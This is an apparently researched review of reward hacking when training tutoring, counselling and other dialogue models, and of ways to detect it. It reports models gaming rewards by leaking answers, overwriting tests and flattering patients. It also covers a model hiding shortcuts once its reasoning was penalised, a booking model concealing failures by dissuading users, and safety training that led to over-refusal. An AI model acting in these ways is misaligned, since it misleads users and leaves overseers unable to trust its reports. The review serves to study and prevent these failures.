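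Yang and colleagues' analysis shows why dropout can't remove the incentive to use a shortcut. If half the criteria count at each step, the shortcut is rewarded half as often, but so is everything else. Each criterion's average effect on training shrinks in the same proportion, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the reduction. Dropout also adds noise, mostly to replies whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but offer the explanation only as an intuition.

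Dropout is weaker when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear formatting and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved the results in both subjects. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training starts, which a developer could combine with dropout.

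### Eight scores for one tutor

The rubric experiments scored single replies, but *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter mathematics tutor with a reward based on whole conversations. A judge scored each conversation on eight qualities: accuracy, not giving away the answer, completeness, manageable explanations, guiding questions, prompting the student to reflect, adapting to the student, and emotional support.

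The scores also depend on completeness. If the judge decides that the tutor stopped before finishing the job, all eight scores become zero, which removes the incentive to end a conversation early while the scores are high. A tutor that gives away the answer can still do well on the other seven qualities, because leaking does not set every score to zero.

PEARL also addresses the scale problem that affected SmartTutor. It compares the conversations in a group on each quality separately, divides by the standard deviation for that quality, and only then averages the eight results. This keeps a quality whose scores vary widely from dominating the others. When the researchers simply averaged the scores, training raised the tutor's score for prompting reflection from 57.9 to 90.8, but its score for not leaking fell from 75.9 to 74.1. With separate comparisons, the score for not leaking rose to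 84.7, and the score for reflection was no lower.

As a side effect, training on these qualities lengthened conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, probably because a longer conversation offers more chances to ask guiding questions and prompt reflection. Chang and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for length. They first rounded each score to one of five levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the penalty too small to push a score into the range of the level below. For example, a top-level conversation that runs ten turns longer than the shortest complete one in its group scores about 0.88 instead of 0.9.

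Such a small deduction can still have a large effect. When all the conversations in a group are at the same level, length is the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. With the penalty, conversations shortened from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The average score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, but the scores for guiding questions and adapting to the student fell by three to five points.

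Those figures come from the judge that supplied the training reward. An outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the finished tutor lower, giving it 76.5 for not leaking where the training judge gave 89.3. But it also scored the untrained model lower, so the average improvement was 15.1 points by its scores, slightly more than the 13.3 by the training judge's. This is good evidence against the kind of divergence seen with the medical rubrics.

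Experienced teachers compared conversations without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred PEARL to the untrained model about two thirds of the time, counting ties as half, but preferred GPT‑5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL. The reward can't account for all of the improvement over the untrained model, because the tutor first learned from 193,000 examples produced with a stronger model. The experiments also used only simulated students, and they never removed the completeness condition by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

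### Paying a model to be unsure

ICPO, which Wang and colleagues used to teach models to hold back on incomplete mathematics problems, rewards different replies depending on whether the problem is complete. A correct answer to a complete problem earns a reward of 1. If a condition has been removed from the problem, a reply earns 1 when a judge classes it as a clarification, a question, discussion, hedging or a refusal, and 0 when it attempts an answer.

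Since the content of the reply doesn't affect the reward, a policy could learn one vague sentence about needing more information and use it whenever a problem looks incomplete.

It can't use that sentence everywhere, because hedging earns nothing on complete problems. But the reward does encourage hedging on hard ones. Let *u* be the chance, as far as the policy can tell, that a problem is incomplete, and *c* its chance of solving the problem if it is complete. Hedging earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*c*, so hedging pays more when

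*u* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

The policy should hedge on an easy problem (*c* = 0.9) only if *u* is above 47%, but on a hard one (*c* = 0.1) it should hedge once *u* is above 9%. It can therefore get more reward by asking for more information than by attempting a difficult problem, even though the user may have already supplied everything.

This shortcut follows from the formula, but the published results don't show that the models learned it. Accuracy on complete problems was about the same as with the ordinary reward (38.2% against 37.8% for the larger model), so the policy can't have been hedging on many problems it could solve. But the test conversations don't show whether its questions were good. The simulated user reveals more of the problem as the conversation goes on, so a model that merely waits can also benefit.

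Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% in these conversations, which matches the gain over the untrained models. Compared with models trained on the ordinary reward, the relative gain was 26% for the smaller model (from 26.1% to 32.8%) and 17% for the larger.

A stricter reward seems possible here. Because the training software removes the condition, it could record what it removed and give credit only to a question that asks for it.

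### When a penalty hides the shortcut

A penalty applies only to what the scorer can detect, so a policy can avoid it by changing its behaviour or by making it harder to see. Google reported a clear case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

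Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If a model writes that it is about to take a shortcut, the developer can find the fault in the reward and fix it. Penalising the model for writing this removes the warning without fixing the fault.

The experiment didn't involve dialogue, so we can't tell from its figures how often a tutor or counsellor would hide a shortcut. A tutor still has the same incentive to hide one if its judge catches open leaks but not questions such as "2+3=?", as does a counsellor trained with the penalties of Baldo and colleagues. In Google's training run, a developer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have recorded a large improvement.

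## Does mixing the training data help?

Mixing the training data helps when a shortcut earns reward on only part of the data, but makes little difference when the shortcut earns reward on all of it. Adding examples of good behaviour has not reliably outweighed a reward that favours bad behaviour, and retraining a reward model on known shortcuts didn't stop the next policy from hacking it.

"Mixed data" can mean any of three things:

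- *Varied problems* change what the policy practises on. They can repair a shortcut that works only on one kind of problem.
- *Added examples* of good behaviour, which the policy learns alongside its rewarded conversations, leave the reward as it was. They can preserve good habits that reward training would otherwise erode.
- *New comparisons* go into a reward model's training set, so they change the reward itself. They can correct a bias that the old comparisons put there, such as a bonus for lists.

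(Varying the simulated users is a separate measure, aimed at the mismatch between simulated and real users.)

### Varied problems

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor on 10,000 problems from seven sources, including Chinese school mathematics and a competition forum. Two sources supplied two thirds of the problems. Before tutoring, the student solved 10% of the forum problems and 38% of those from the easiest source. Despite this variety, the version of the tutor trained without a penalty leaked the solution in 89.5% of its test conversations.

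Let *g*ᵢ be the average extra reward the tutor gets from leaking the answer instead of guiding the student on problems from source *i*, and let *w*ᵢ be that source's share of the data. Over the mixture, the tutor averages Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ more reward by leaking than by guiding. If every *g*ᵢ is positive, this sum is positive whatever the shares are. The student failed most problems even from the easiest source, so stating the answer could raise the score on all seven sources.

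Mixing the training data can help only if leaking earns less reward than guiding on some of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaking earns 0.50 more than guiding when the student can reread the conversation during the exam, but 0.10 less when the exam is a new problem and the tutor's words are blanked out. If a share *m* of the conversations end with the new problem, leaking earns on average 0.50(1 − *m*) − 0.10*m* more than guiding, which is negative only when *m* is above about 83%.

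Even then, the tutor must not be able to tell which exam is coming. Otherwise, it can leak answers before one exam and guide the student before the other, much as the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment encouraged only susceptible users.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) dealt with a shortcut that does depend on the kind of prompt. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on harmful requests and rewarded any reply that a moderation program rated harmless. A model could earn full reward under this rule by refusing everything, or by answering a question about Molotov cocktails with the remark that cocktails are sweet. The reward soon stopped rising, the replies became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too.

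They then mixed in harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous, and used a reward model to score how helpful the replies were. Refusals score low on these requests, so the model could no longer get a high reward by refusing everything. The researchers varied the share of harmful requests from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer but also led it to refuse more harmless requests. Adding the requests that only sound dangerous reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe.

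In this case the model should tell the kinds of prompt apart, because developers want that skill. But the harmless prompts came with their own reward, so the benefit can't be attributed to variety alone. When Kim and colleagues used the helpfulness reward model on the harmful requests, without mixing in any others, they got a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, though over a narrower range. All their tests used single replies.

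### The proportions can matter too

Changing the mix can also make a model less likely to learn a shortcut that still works. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests for its own code. On hard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, it learned to exploit the loophole in all ten training runs. With enough easier problems in the mix to raise the initial success rate to 49%, it did so in six out of ten. Training for twice as long with the easier problems made little difference, so they hadn't merely delayed the exploit.

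A plausible explanation is that GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose one of 16 attempts cheats and passes, and the other 15 are honest. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the cheating attempt has an advantage of about 0.75 when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, and about 0.48 when they succeed 49% of the time. Honest successes also get a positive advantage, so training reinforces them.

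This may apply to tutoring, because the student solved most problems in the Zurich training set less than 10% of the time. Easier problems would have reduced the benefit of leaking, but also left the tutor less to teach.

Wong and colleagues also trained a model to answer patients' medical questions. Half the patients suggested a correct diagnosis and half a wrong one. The reward was 1 for matching a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. A model that always agreed with the patient would therefore average 0.75. If every patient suggested a wrong diagnosis, always agreeing would average only 0.5, but the model could then learn to reject every suggestion. Wong and colleagues tested only the even split, and the model became more sycophantic.

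### Adding examples of good behaviour

Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into every round of their training on simulated users' ratings. They used two public collections of paired replies, treating the better reply in each pair as a good example and the worse one as a bad example. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Neither collection worked much better than the other.

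The added examples probably had little effect because they didn't cover the situations in which harmful replies were rewarded. Suppose a user who depends on the chatbot asks for permission to keep gambling. The safety data may contain nothing similar, while the simulated users consistently rate encouragement higher. A policy can then learn to behave well on the safety examples and still encourage this user. The results on standard tests fit this explanation, since the added data improved the models' scores for sycophancy and toxic language but didn't make the therapy-style conversations less harmful.

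The researchers also tried removing bad examples. GPT‑4o-mini read the conversations chosen for training and rejected those it considered harmful. They tried four versions of this filter:

| Filter | What it did |
|---|---|
| General instructions | Discarded conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully |
| Written principles | Did the same, with a list of principles to apply |
| Five-point scale | Discarded conversations with a harm score above 2 |
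| Negative examples | Used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do |

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour and generally worked better than adding safety data. No version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and negative examples were not additive when the two were combined.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. But the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This hides the error without a false statement, and it is harder for a judge to recognise as manipulation. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

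The filter failed differently in the therapy-style and political conversations. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, and the remaining ones were much milder than the model's usual replies. The model still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases. A developer who inspected only the filtered training data could therefore miss the harmful behavior the model was learning.

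### Good examples instead of reinforcement learning

Few experiments seem to have mixed good examples into reinforcement learning on whole conversations and then measured shortcuts. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made a related comparison by training tutors on examples instead of with reinforcement learning. They generated eight conversations for each of a sample of problems, kept those that the judges accepted, and trained a tutor to imitate about 14,000 of the resulting examples. They trained another tutor on 36,000 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair were about the same problem, but one had earned more reward.

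| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leakage | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Imitating accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained on pairs | 16.4 | 35.6% | 76.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard variant | 12.6 | 5.3% | 73.6% |

The tutor that imitated accepted conversations leaked more often than the untrained one, even though the judges had rejected conversations with obvious leaks. The increase of 6.7 points on 500 test problems is a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test used a different judge, which may have flagged leaks that the training judge accepted. The tutor also learned only from finished conversations, so it never practised recovering from its own poor replies.

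The imitating tutor lost 9.4 points on MATH500, a mathematics test, compared with 1.8 for the tutor trained by reinforcement learning. Getting worse at mathematics can also make a tutor worse at teaching. On MathTutorBench, the imitating tutor's score for judging whether a student's solution was correct fell from 0.63 to 0.27, though it got better at locating mistakes (from 0.39 to 0.45) and correcting them (from 0.04 to 0.10). Reinforcement learning sometimes lowered scores too. The tutor trained at λ = 0.75 fell from 0.87 to 0.79 on the benchmark's problem-solving task, nearly as far as the imitating tutor, which fell to 0.77.

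Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that developers should combine the two methods carefully. Their comparison doesn't show the effect of combining them, because a penalty for leaking could correct habits the model learned by imitation.

### New comparisons for a reward model

A reward model learns its biases from comparisons, so new comparisons should be able to correct them. Baldo and colleagues tested this on their counselling reward model. Their penalty-writing system had already listed 20 bad habits and produced many replies that showed them. From these replies they built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a preferred reply that showed none of the habits and a rejected reply to the same conversation that showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model.

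The retrained reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained on this reward model alone still had a MindEval score that rose and then fell. The evolving penalties gave better results than the retrained reward model alone.

The test accuracy doesn't show whether the retraining removed the old biases. A reward model can choose correctly in most ordinary pairs and still score a habit too highly, if that habit rarely changes which reply it picks. A better check would measure how often the new reward model prefers a reply with one of the 20 habits to an equally good reply without it.

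Baldo and colleagues reran their penalty-writing system with the new reward model and found 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. But at least six closely resemble habits that the new pairs were supposed to discourage, including stacked questions, offering a choice of answers, and repeating the patient's words before asking something. The lists don't show how common each habit was, so the retraining may have made the old habits rarer without eliminating them.

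Some of the new habits are almost the opposite of the old ones. One was ending a conversation with a curt "Night." or "Talk soon." Many of the old habits involved padding, so the new pairs may have led the reward model to favour short replies too strongly.

The way the researchers chose the preferred replies may also have limited the correction. Each had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, and psychologists didn't label the new pairs. If the old model overrated some feature that wasn't on the list, many preferred replies probably had that feature, and training on them could strengthen the bias.

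The rejected reply also didn't have to be one that the old model had scored too highly. Training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin changes its scores very little. The test would have been stronger if it had used pairs that the old model ranked incorrectly and psychologists had confirmed those errors.

More ordinary comparisons would probably have helped even less. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 30,000 to 45,000 raises it by only about 2%.

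Baldo and colleagues argue that a policy is likely to find new ways to exploit a corrected reward model, so developers need to look for shortcuts during training. But they retrained the reward model only once and kept it fixed while the new policy trained. Every 25 steps, Gul and colleagues retrained the detector that scored their simulated users. Retraining a counsellor's reward model that often would require new comparisons throughout training, and if psychologists had to make them, it would cost far more than having a language model write penalties.

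## How can a gap between the score and the service be detected?

A developer can detect a gap by tracking a measure that isn't part of the reward and comparing the two during training. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure falls, the policy has probably learned a shortcut. But held-out measures can miss shortcuts too. The Zurich tutor is a useful example of several ways this can happen, because its makers published most of what an outsider needs to test it.

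### Plotting the two scores

The developer saves a copy of the policy at regular intervals, for example every 25 training steps, and tests each copy on the same held-out problems. The developer then plots the held-out scores alongside the training reward and looks for the point where they diverge. A plot like this showed the counselling model's MindEval score falling while its reward-model score was still rising.

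A small difference between copies is weak evidence that one is better. If half of 500 test conversations contain a leak, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so two equally leaky copies can differ by 6 points by chance. Among 20 equally good copies, each tested on its own 500 conversations, the one with the best score will look about 4 points better than it is. A developer who uses a held-out measure to decide when to stop training therefore needs a second one to judge the result.

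Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues published scores for their finished tutors but no plot of this kind. The scores can show that two measures diverged, but not when in training this happened.

### Changing the judge, the criteria or the users

Testing with a second judge can reveal that the policy has learned the quirks of the first. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested with a judge from another model family, but gave it the training judge's instructions about leaks. They also wanted several judges in the reward to avoid overfitting to any one of them, but all four verdicts on each conversation came from the same model.

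Testing a model on criteria other than its reward can reveal what the reward leaves out. Macina and colleagues trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, and students improved almost equally on a new problem whichever version taught them. The last two columns show how often a separate reward model scored the tutor's reply above a human teacher's on two collections of tutoring conversations.

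| Version of the reward | Learning gain on a new problem | Solution given away | Wins over teachers, MathDial | Wins over teachers, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| No penalty for leaks or false statements | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Exam on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

A developer who watched only the learning gain would have judged the three tutors equally good. The held-out measures aren't fully consistent either, since the version without penalties did slightly better than the full one on Eedi. Each row comes from a single run.

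In the chess experiment by Yang and colleagues, one tutor was trained with GPT‑5.4 as the student, and its reward had no term for factual errors. Human raters found markedly more severe factual errors in that tutor's advice.

Cross-simulator tests pair the model with different users to find tricks that work only on the simulated user from training. These users can also provoke behaviour that the training user never provoked, such as the model giving in to a student who keeps asking for the answer.

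### A separate score for teaching

The Zurich tutor's main outside test was *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same lab. It tests three skills: solving problems, understanding a student's mistakes, and writing the teacher's next reply.

There is no single right way for a teacher to reply to a student, so researchers trained a small reward model to score replies. The training data consisted of pairs in which, for example, the better reply asked a guiding question and the worse one contained part of the solution. They tested the model on 482 replies by novice tutors that expert teachers had improved. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time, while language models prompted as judges picked that version less than 70% of the time.

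Without changing the training reward, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used this reward model to score every reply in the tutor's own conversations and to run the benchmark's tasks, in which the tutor adds one reply to a conversation that a human teacher has started. The win rate, which the table gives for the basic task, is the share of these added replies that score above the teacher's.

| Tutor | Leakage in its own conversations | Teaching score in its own conversations | Win rate on single replies |
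|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | −0.2 | 37% |
| λ = 0 | 89.5% | −2.8 | 39% |
| λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 3.9 | 48% |
| λ = 1.25 | 15.1% | 3.6 | 57% |
| Imitating accepted conversations | 36.0% | −0.3 | 64% |

For the tutor trained without a penalty, the gap showed up in the teaching score for its own conversations, which fell by 2.6 points even though its student's solve-rate gain had tripled. On single replies, however, the same tutor did slightly better than the untrained model in all four of the benchmark's reply-writing tasks. The tutor with the highest win rate in the table leaked more often than the untrained one.

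This is probably because the tutor had learned to state the solution in its own conversations, under the instructions used in training. The benchmark uses different instructions, and a human teacher has already steered its conversations, so the habit may not appear there. Macina and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their 2026 retest. The published Zurich tutor gave away most solutions in its own conversations, but it still beat the human teacher on 67% of single replies from MathDial. Developers therefore need to test whole conversations that the policy has conducted from the start.

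The benchmark's reward model may not be reliable for whole conversations, though. Chang and colleagues had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues. The MathTutorBench reward model matched the teachers' judgments on 50.7% of the pairs, no better than guessing, and did no better on the pairs with the clearest difference. GPT‑5.1 matched them on 78.3%. Chang and colleagues were presenting a competing reward model, which reached 82.0%, and the MathTutorBench model was built for single replies, but small differences in the teaching scores above still deserve little weight.

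### What outsiders can check

An open evaluation setup contains the code, every model's prompts, the training settings (hyperparameters), saved copies of the policy (checkpoints) and conversation transcripts. The Zurich release includes at least some of each. Two finished tutors are online, *TutorRL-7B* from eth-nlped and ETH Zurich's *TutorRL-7B-think*, which can plan its replies in hidden notes. The paper includes the main prompts and five example conversations.

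Outsiders can use the code and settings to repeat the training or change one part of it, and they can read the prompts to see what a score covers. Anyone with a checkpoint can test the finished tutor under conditions its makers didn't try, as Macina and colleagues did with their stricter rule.

Wei and colleagues reused the test setup for their own tutor but copied the other tutors' figures from the original paper, so their table doesn't verify those figures. Their tutor's slight lead is somewhat more convincing because it trained with a different student model from the one in the test, while the Zurich tutor trained with the same one.

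Published figures also make mistakes easier to spot. Wei and colleagues report that leakage fell from 15.1% to 12.9% and describe this as an improvement of 14.6 percentage points. The drop is 2.2 percentage points, or 14.6% of the original rate.

Both online checkpoints are fully trained tutors, so plotting the scores over training would require running the training again. Repeating it a few times at the same λ would also show how much of the unevenness in the λ sweep was due to chance.

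### A "good example" with the wrong answer

One of the printed conversations is about a student who mistakenly presses √*x* instead of *x*² on a calculator and gets 9. The question is what the answer should have been. The student must have entered 81, because √81 = 9, so the right answer is 81² = 6561.

The tutor, trained at λ = 0.75, starts well by asking what the 9 shows about the original number. It then states that the number must be 9² and has the student work out that this is 81. Next it makes the mistake of telling the student that the correct answer would have been 81. It adds "we're not giving the answer away" and asks for the answer. The student says 81, and the tutor praises the student for figuring it out alone.

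Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this conversation as a good example of guiding a student without directly giving the answer. They present a conversation about the same problem with another model, DeepSeek‑V3, as a bad example because the model solves everything itself. That conversation ends with 6561.

The label "good example" describes the form of the conversation: short messages, frequent questions and a student who takes part. It doesn't mean that the mathematics is right or that the student understood it. It doesn't even mean that the tutor let the student answer first, since here the tutor stated what it thought was the answer before asking for it.

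The judges' instructions have the same limitation. They cover leaks and style but don't include checking whether the mathematics is correct, so a judge that followed them carefully could accept a conversation that teaches something false.

The main training reward includes a term for correct answers, the only part that penalizes false teaching. If the student model wrote 81 in all eight final answers, this conversation would earn 0 even if the judge approved it. An open leak of 6561 that led to eight correct answers would earn 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

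This was probably not an isolated error. In the 2026 retest, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the factual correctness of whole conversations from 1 to 5. *TutorRL-7B* scored 2.66, only slightly above the 2.40 of the model it came from, while the lab's new 27-billion-parameter tutor scored 4.56. The new tutor's reward penalizes any conversation in which a judge finds that the tutor stated something false or confirmed a student's error. It should penalize the calculator conversation if the judge notices the mistake.

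### Students who press for the answer

The simulated students in these tests mostly cooperate, but many real students just want the answer. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested tutors on 240 school mathematics problems with students meant to press for the answer. Each tutor had the correct solution and instructions not to reveal it.

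One simulated student was a general-purpose model prompted to press for the answer. It mostly cooperated and often solved the problem itself, so it is the study's closest match to an ordinary student. The researchers trained another student to keep pressing. The table shows how often each tutor gave the final answer. The last three tutors listed had been trained to teach.

| Tutor | Mostly cooperative student | Insistent student |
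|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 82% |
| TutorRL-7B | 17% | 83% |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 70% |
| MathDial-SFT | 40% | 70% |

With the mostly cooperative student, all three tutors trained for teaching leaked the answer more often than the three general-purpose models. *TutorRL-7B* is best compared with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it came from, and their leakage rates were nearly identical with both students. When the insistent student got the answer, it took an average of 8.7 turns with *TutorRL-7B* and 6.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. The Zurich training seems to have delayed the leak without preventing it, which isn't surprising, since the simulated student in training never pressed for the answer.

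Zhao and colleagues counted revealing the final answer as a leak, but not revealing the decisive steps, so their rates aren't comparable with those from Zurich. A language model made the final decision about each suspected leak. Its decisions agreed well with those of two human annotators, but the annotators checked only 30 tutor replies.

The study also shows that a test user may put too little pressure on the tutor. With the three general-purpose tutors, the prompted student gave the answer itself in 61% to 75% of conversations. Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer only 4% of the time, but it had faced very little pressure, so a developer who saw that figure might wrongly conclude that it resists pressure.

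Zhao and colleagues then had the tutors reason about how to guide the student before each reply. With the insistent student, this cut leakage from 70% to 3% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 82% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT‑5 withheld the answer much more reliably than the smaller models, though some of its hints gave too much away. The study didn't measure the quality of the hints, so a tutor that refused to help at all would also have scored well.

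### When the held-out measure fails

Two judges may miss the same disguised leaks. Suppose each judge misses 30% of them. Only 9% get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 30% do if they miss the same ones. In that case the second judge catches no leaks that the first one missed.

A developer can rotate judges so that the policy can't adapt to any one of them. This should help against the quirks of a single judge, but not against weaknesses that all the judges share. The policies that learned to mislead their gold judge also misled GPT‑4.1, which wasn't used in training. Researchers don't seem to have compared rotating judges with a fixed judge when training a tutor. There is better evidence for checking judges against people first, since Chang and colleagues' comparison with teachers separated useful judges from one that did no better than chance.

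Public benchmarks can become targets. Macina and colleagues warn that models could hack the scoring model of their benchmark or exploit unknown patterns in its data. They also describe the benchmark's type of problem-solving test as saturated and contaminated, meaning that models already score near the top and may have seen the questions in training. Developers now present scores on the benchmark as evidence of better teaching. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports that training for education raised the win rates of its 4- and 9-billion-parameter models by 55 and 61 points. Readers can't tell from a win rate whether a model teaches better or just matches the scoring model's preferences more closely, though nothing suggests that these models gamed the test.

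A model that is given the scoring criteria can score higher even without training. Macina and colleagues tested tutors on TutorMoments, a benchmark that uses a simulated student to replay moments from real tutoring. When the tutor's instructions included the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8's score for demanding rigorous reasoning rose from 0.48 to 0.92. It may have taught better, but comparing its score with that of a tutor that wasn't given the criteria would be misleading.

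Private test items keep developers from training on the questions, though developers can still train on the criteria. They also make the test less open, so one compromise is to publish the code, the prompts and most of the items, and keep the rest private for later tests. Writing new items need not take much work. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite existing problems with new numbers or a new story, and kept a new version only if the model got the same answer when it solved the problem afresh. Little direct evidence shows how well private items expose shortcuts in tutoring.

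An average can hide how a model behaves with a small group of users. Suppose 2% of students press as hard as the insistent student and the rest behave like the cooperative one. The average leakage of *TutorRL-7B* would then be 18.3% instead of 17%, a difference too small to notice in a test of 500 conversations. Reporting the two groups separately would show leakage of 17% and 83%. Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that separate reporting works, at least for a group that the developer has thought to test.

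Detecting the gap also requires deliberate sampling. Among 500 random students, only about 10 would belong to the insistent 2%. Estimating a group's leakage to within ten percentage points can take around 100 conversations, so a developer sampling at random would need about 5,000 conversations to find enough insistent students.

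## What must be tested with people before release, for example in schools?

To find out whether an AI tutor teaches, a developer has to test whether students can later solve new problems without it. In trials with students, practice scores have risen while unaided exam scores have fallen. Official rules in England and the EU call for testing before release but don't require this kind of test.

### What a simulated student can't show

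The student model in the Zurich experiment learns nothing from its tutor, because its *weights*, the numbers that store what a language model has learned, stay fixed. The tutor only adds words to the transcript. Testing the student model again a month later would be meaningless, because it would do as well as on the first day if it could still read the transcript and no better than before the lesson if it couldn't.

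Human students forget, lose patience and ask their friends. Scarlatos and colleagues found that they also make different mistakes from simulated students. The Berkeley study of writing assistants showed that better automated scores don't guarantee that people will notice any benefit. The user testing that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues call for would therefore provide evidence that their own experiment could not.

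Suppose a tutor helps a student with quadratic equations. Researchers can measure its success in four ways:

| Measure | What the student does | What a good result may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success during practice | Solves an equation with the tutor's help | The tutor may have given the answer |
| Immediate test | Solves a similar equation alone after the lesson | The student may soon forget the steps |
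| Delayed test | Solves a similar equation alone a month later | The student may know only this type of problem |
| Transfer | Solves a problem about the area of a garden, which doesn't mention quadratics | The student may forget this too, unless the test is also delayed |

The most demanding test is a transfer problem given a month later, which is close to what Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say would show real learning. Their training reward belongs in the first row, because the student model answers with the tutor's words still in its context.

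### Better practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with Turkish high-school students. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT‑4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Nearly 1,000 students took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' university.

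According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. All the students then took an exam on the topic without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same.

Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations to compare tests with different scales. In a comparison of trials, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports exam effects of −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor, based on 839 students.

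A developer who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base was better than no chatbot, but students who had used it did worse on the exam than those who had no chatbot. Students using the less harmful of the two chatbots did score higher in practice, probably in part because GPT Base made mistakes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes students copying its flawed answers onto their practice sheets without understanding them. The students also misjudged how much they had learned, so their ratings would have been a poor reward.

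The GPT Tutor result is more relevant to a tutor trained not to leak answers. Giving hints instead of answers prevented most of the harm, but students using GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems and still did no better on the exam. A low leakage rate therefore doesn't show that students are learning more. The trial was too small to rule out a slight benefit or a slight harm. The exam also covered the topic students had just practised, so it didn't measure long-term memory or transfer to other topics.

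Bastani and colleagues showed that students' success during practice can diverge from their unaided performance, which makes reward hacking possible. They did not train either chatbot on a tutoring reward, so their experiment doesn't show a model learning to exploit the difference.

### LearnLM in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools that already used Eedi's online mathematics platform. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others chatted with a tutor. For each session, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human.

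Seventeen experienced teachers acted as tutors and supervisors. In LearnLM's sessions they read every message it drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. The results were:

| Share of students who answered correctly | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
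| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row measures transfer, because the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the previous one. LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the LearnLM Team put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. This is encouraging but not conclusive. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about three times as many sessions.

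The apparent benefit of tutoring also varied greatly between measures. Human tutors beat the hints by 26 points on the question the student had just got wrong, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. The trial had no long-term test, so it is unknown how much of either advantage lasted.

The supervisors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts without edits. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful content. When supervisors edited a draft, the most common reason (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had run out of patience. One tutor described students who had the right answer and wanted to leave.

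This fits the suspicion that simulated students are too patient. It also means the trial tested LearnLM together with an experienced teacher. Without the teacher, the model might have lost some of those students.

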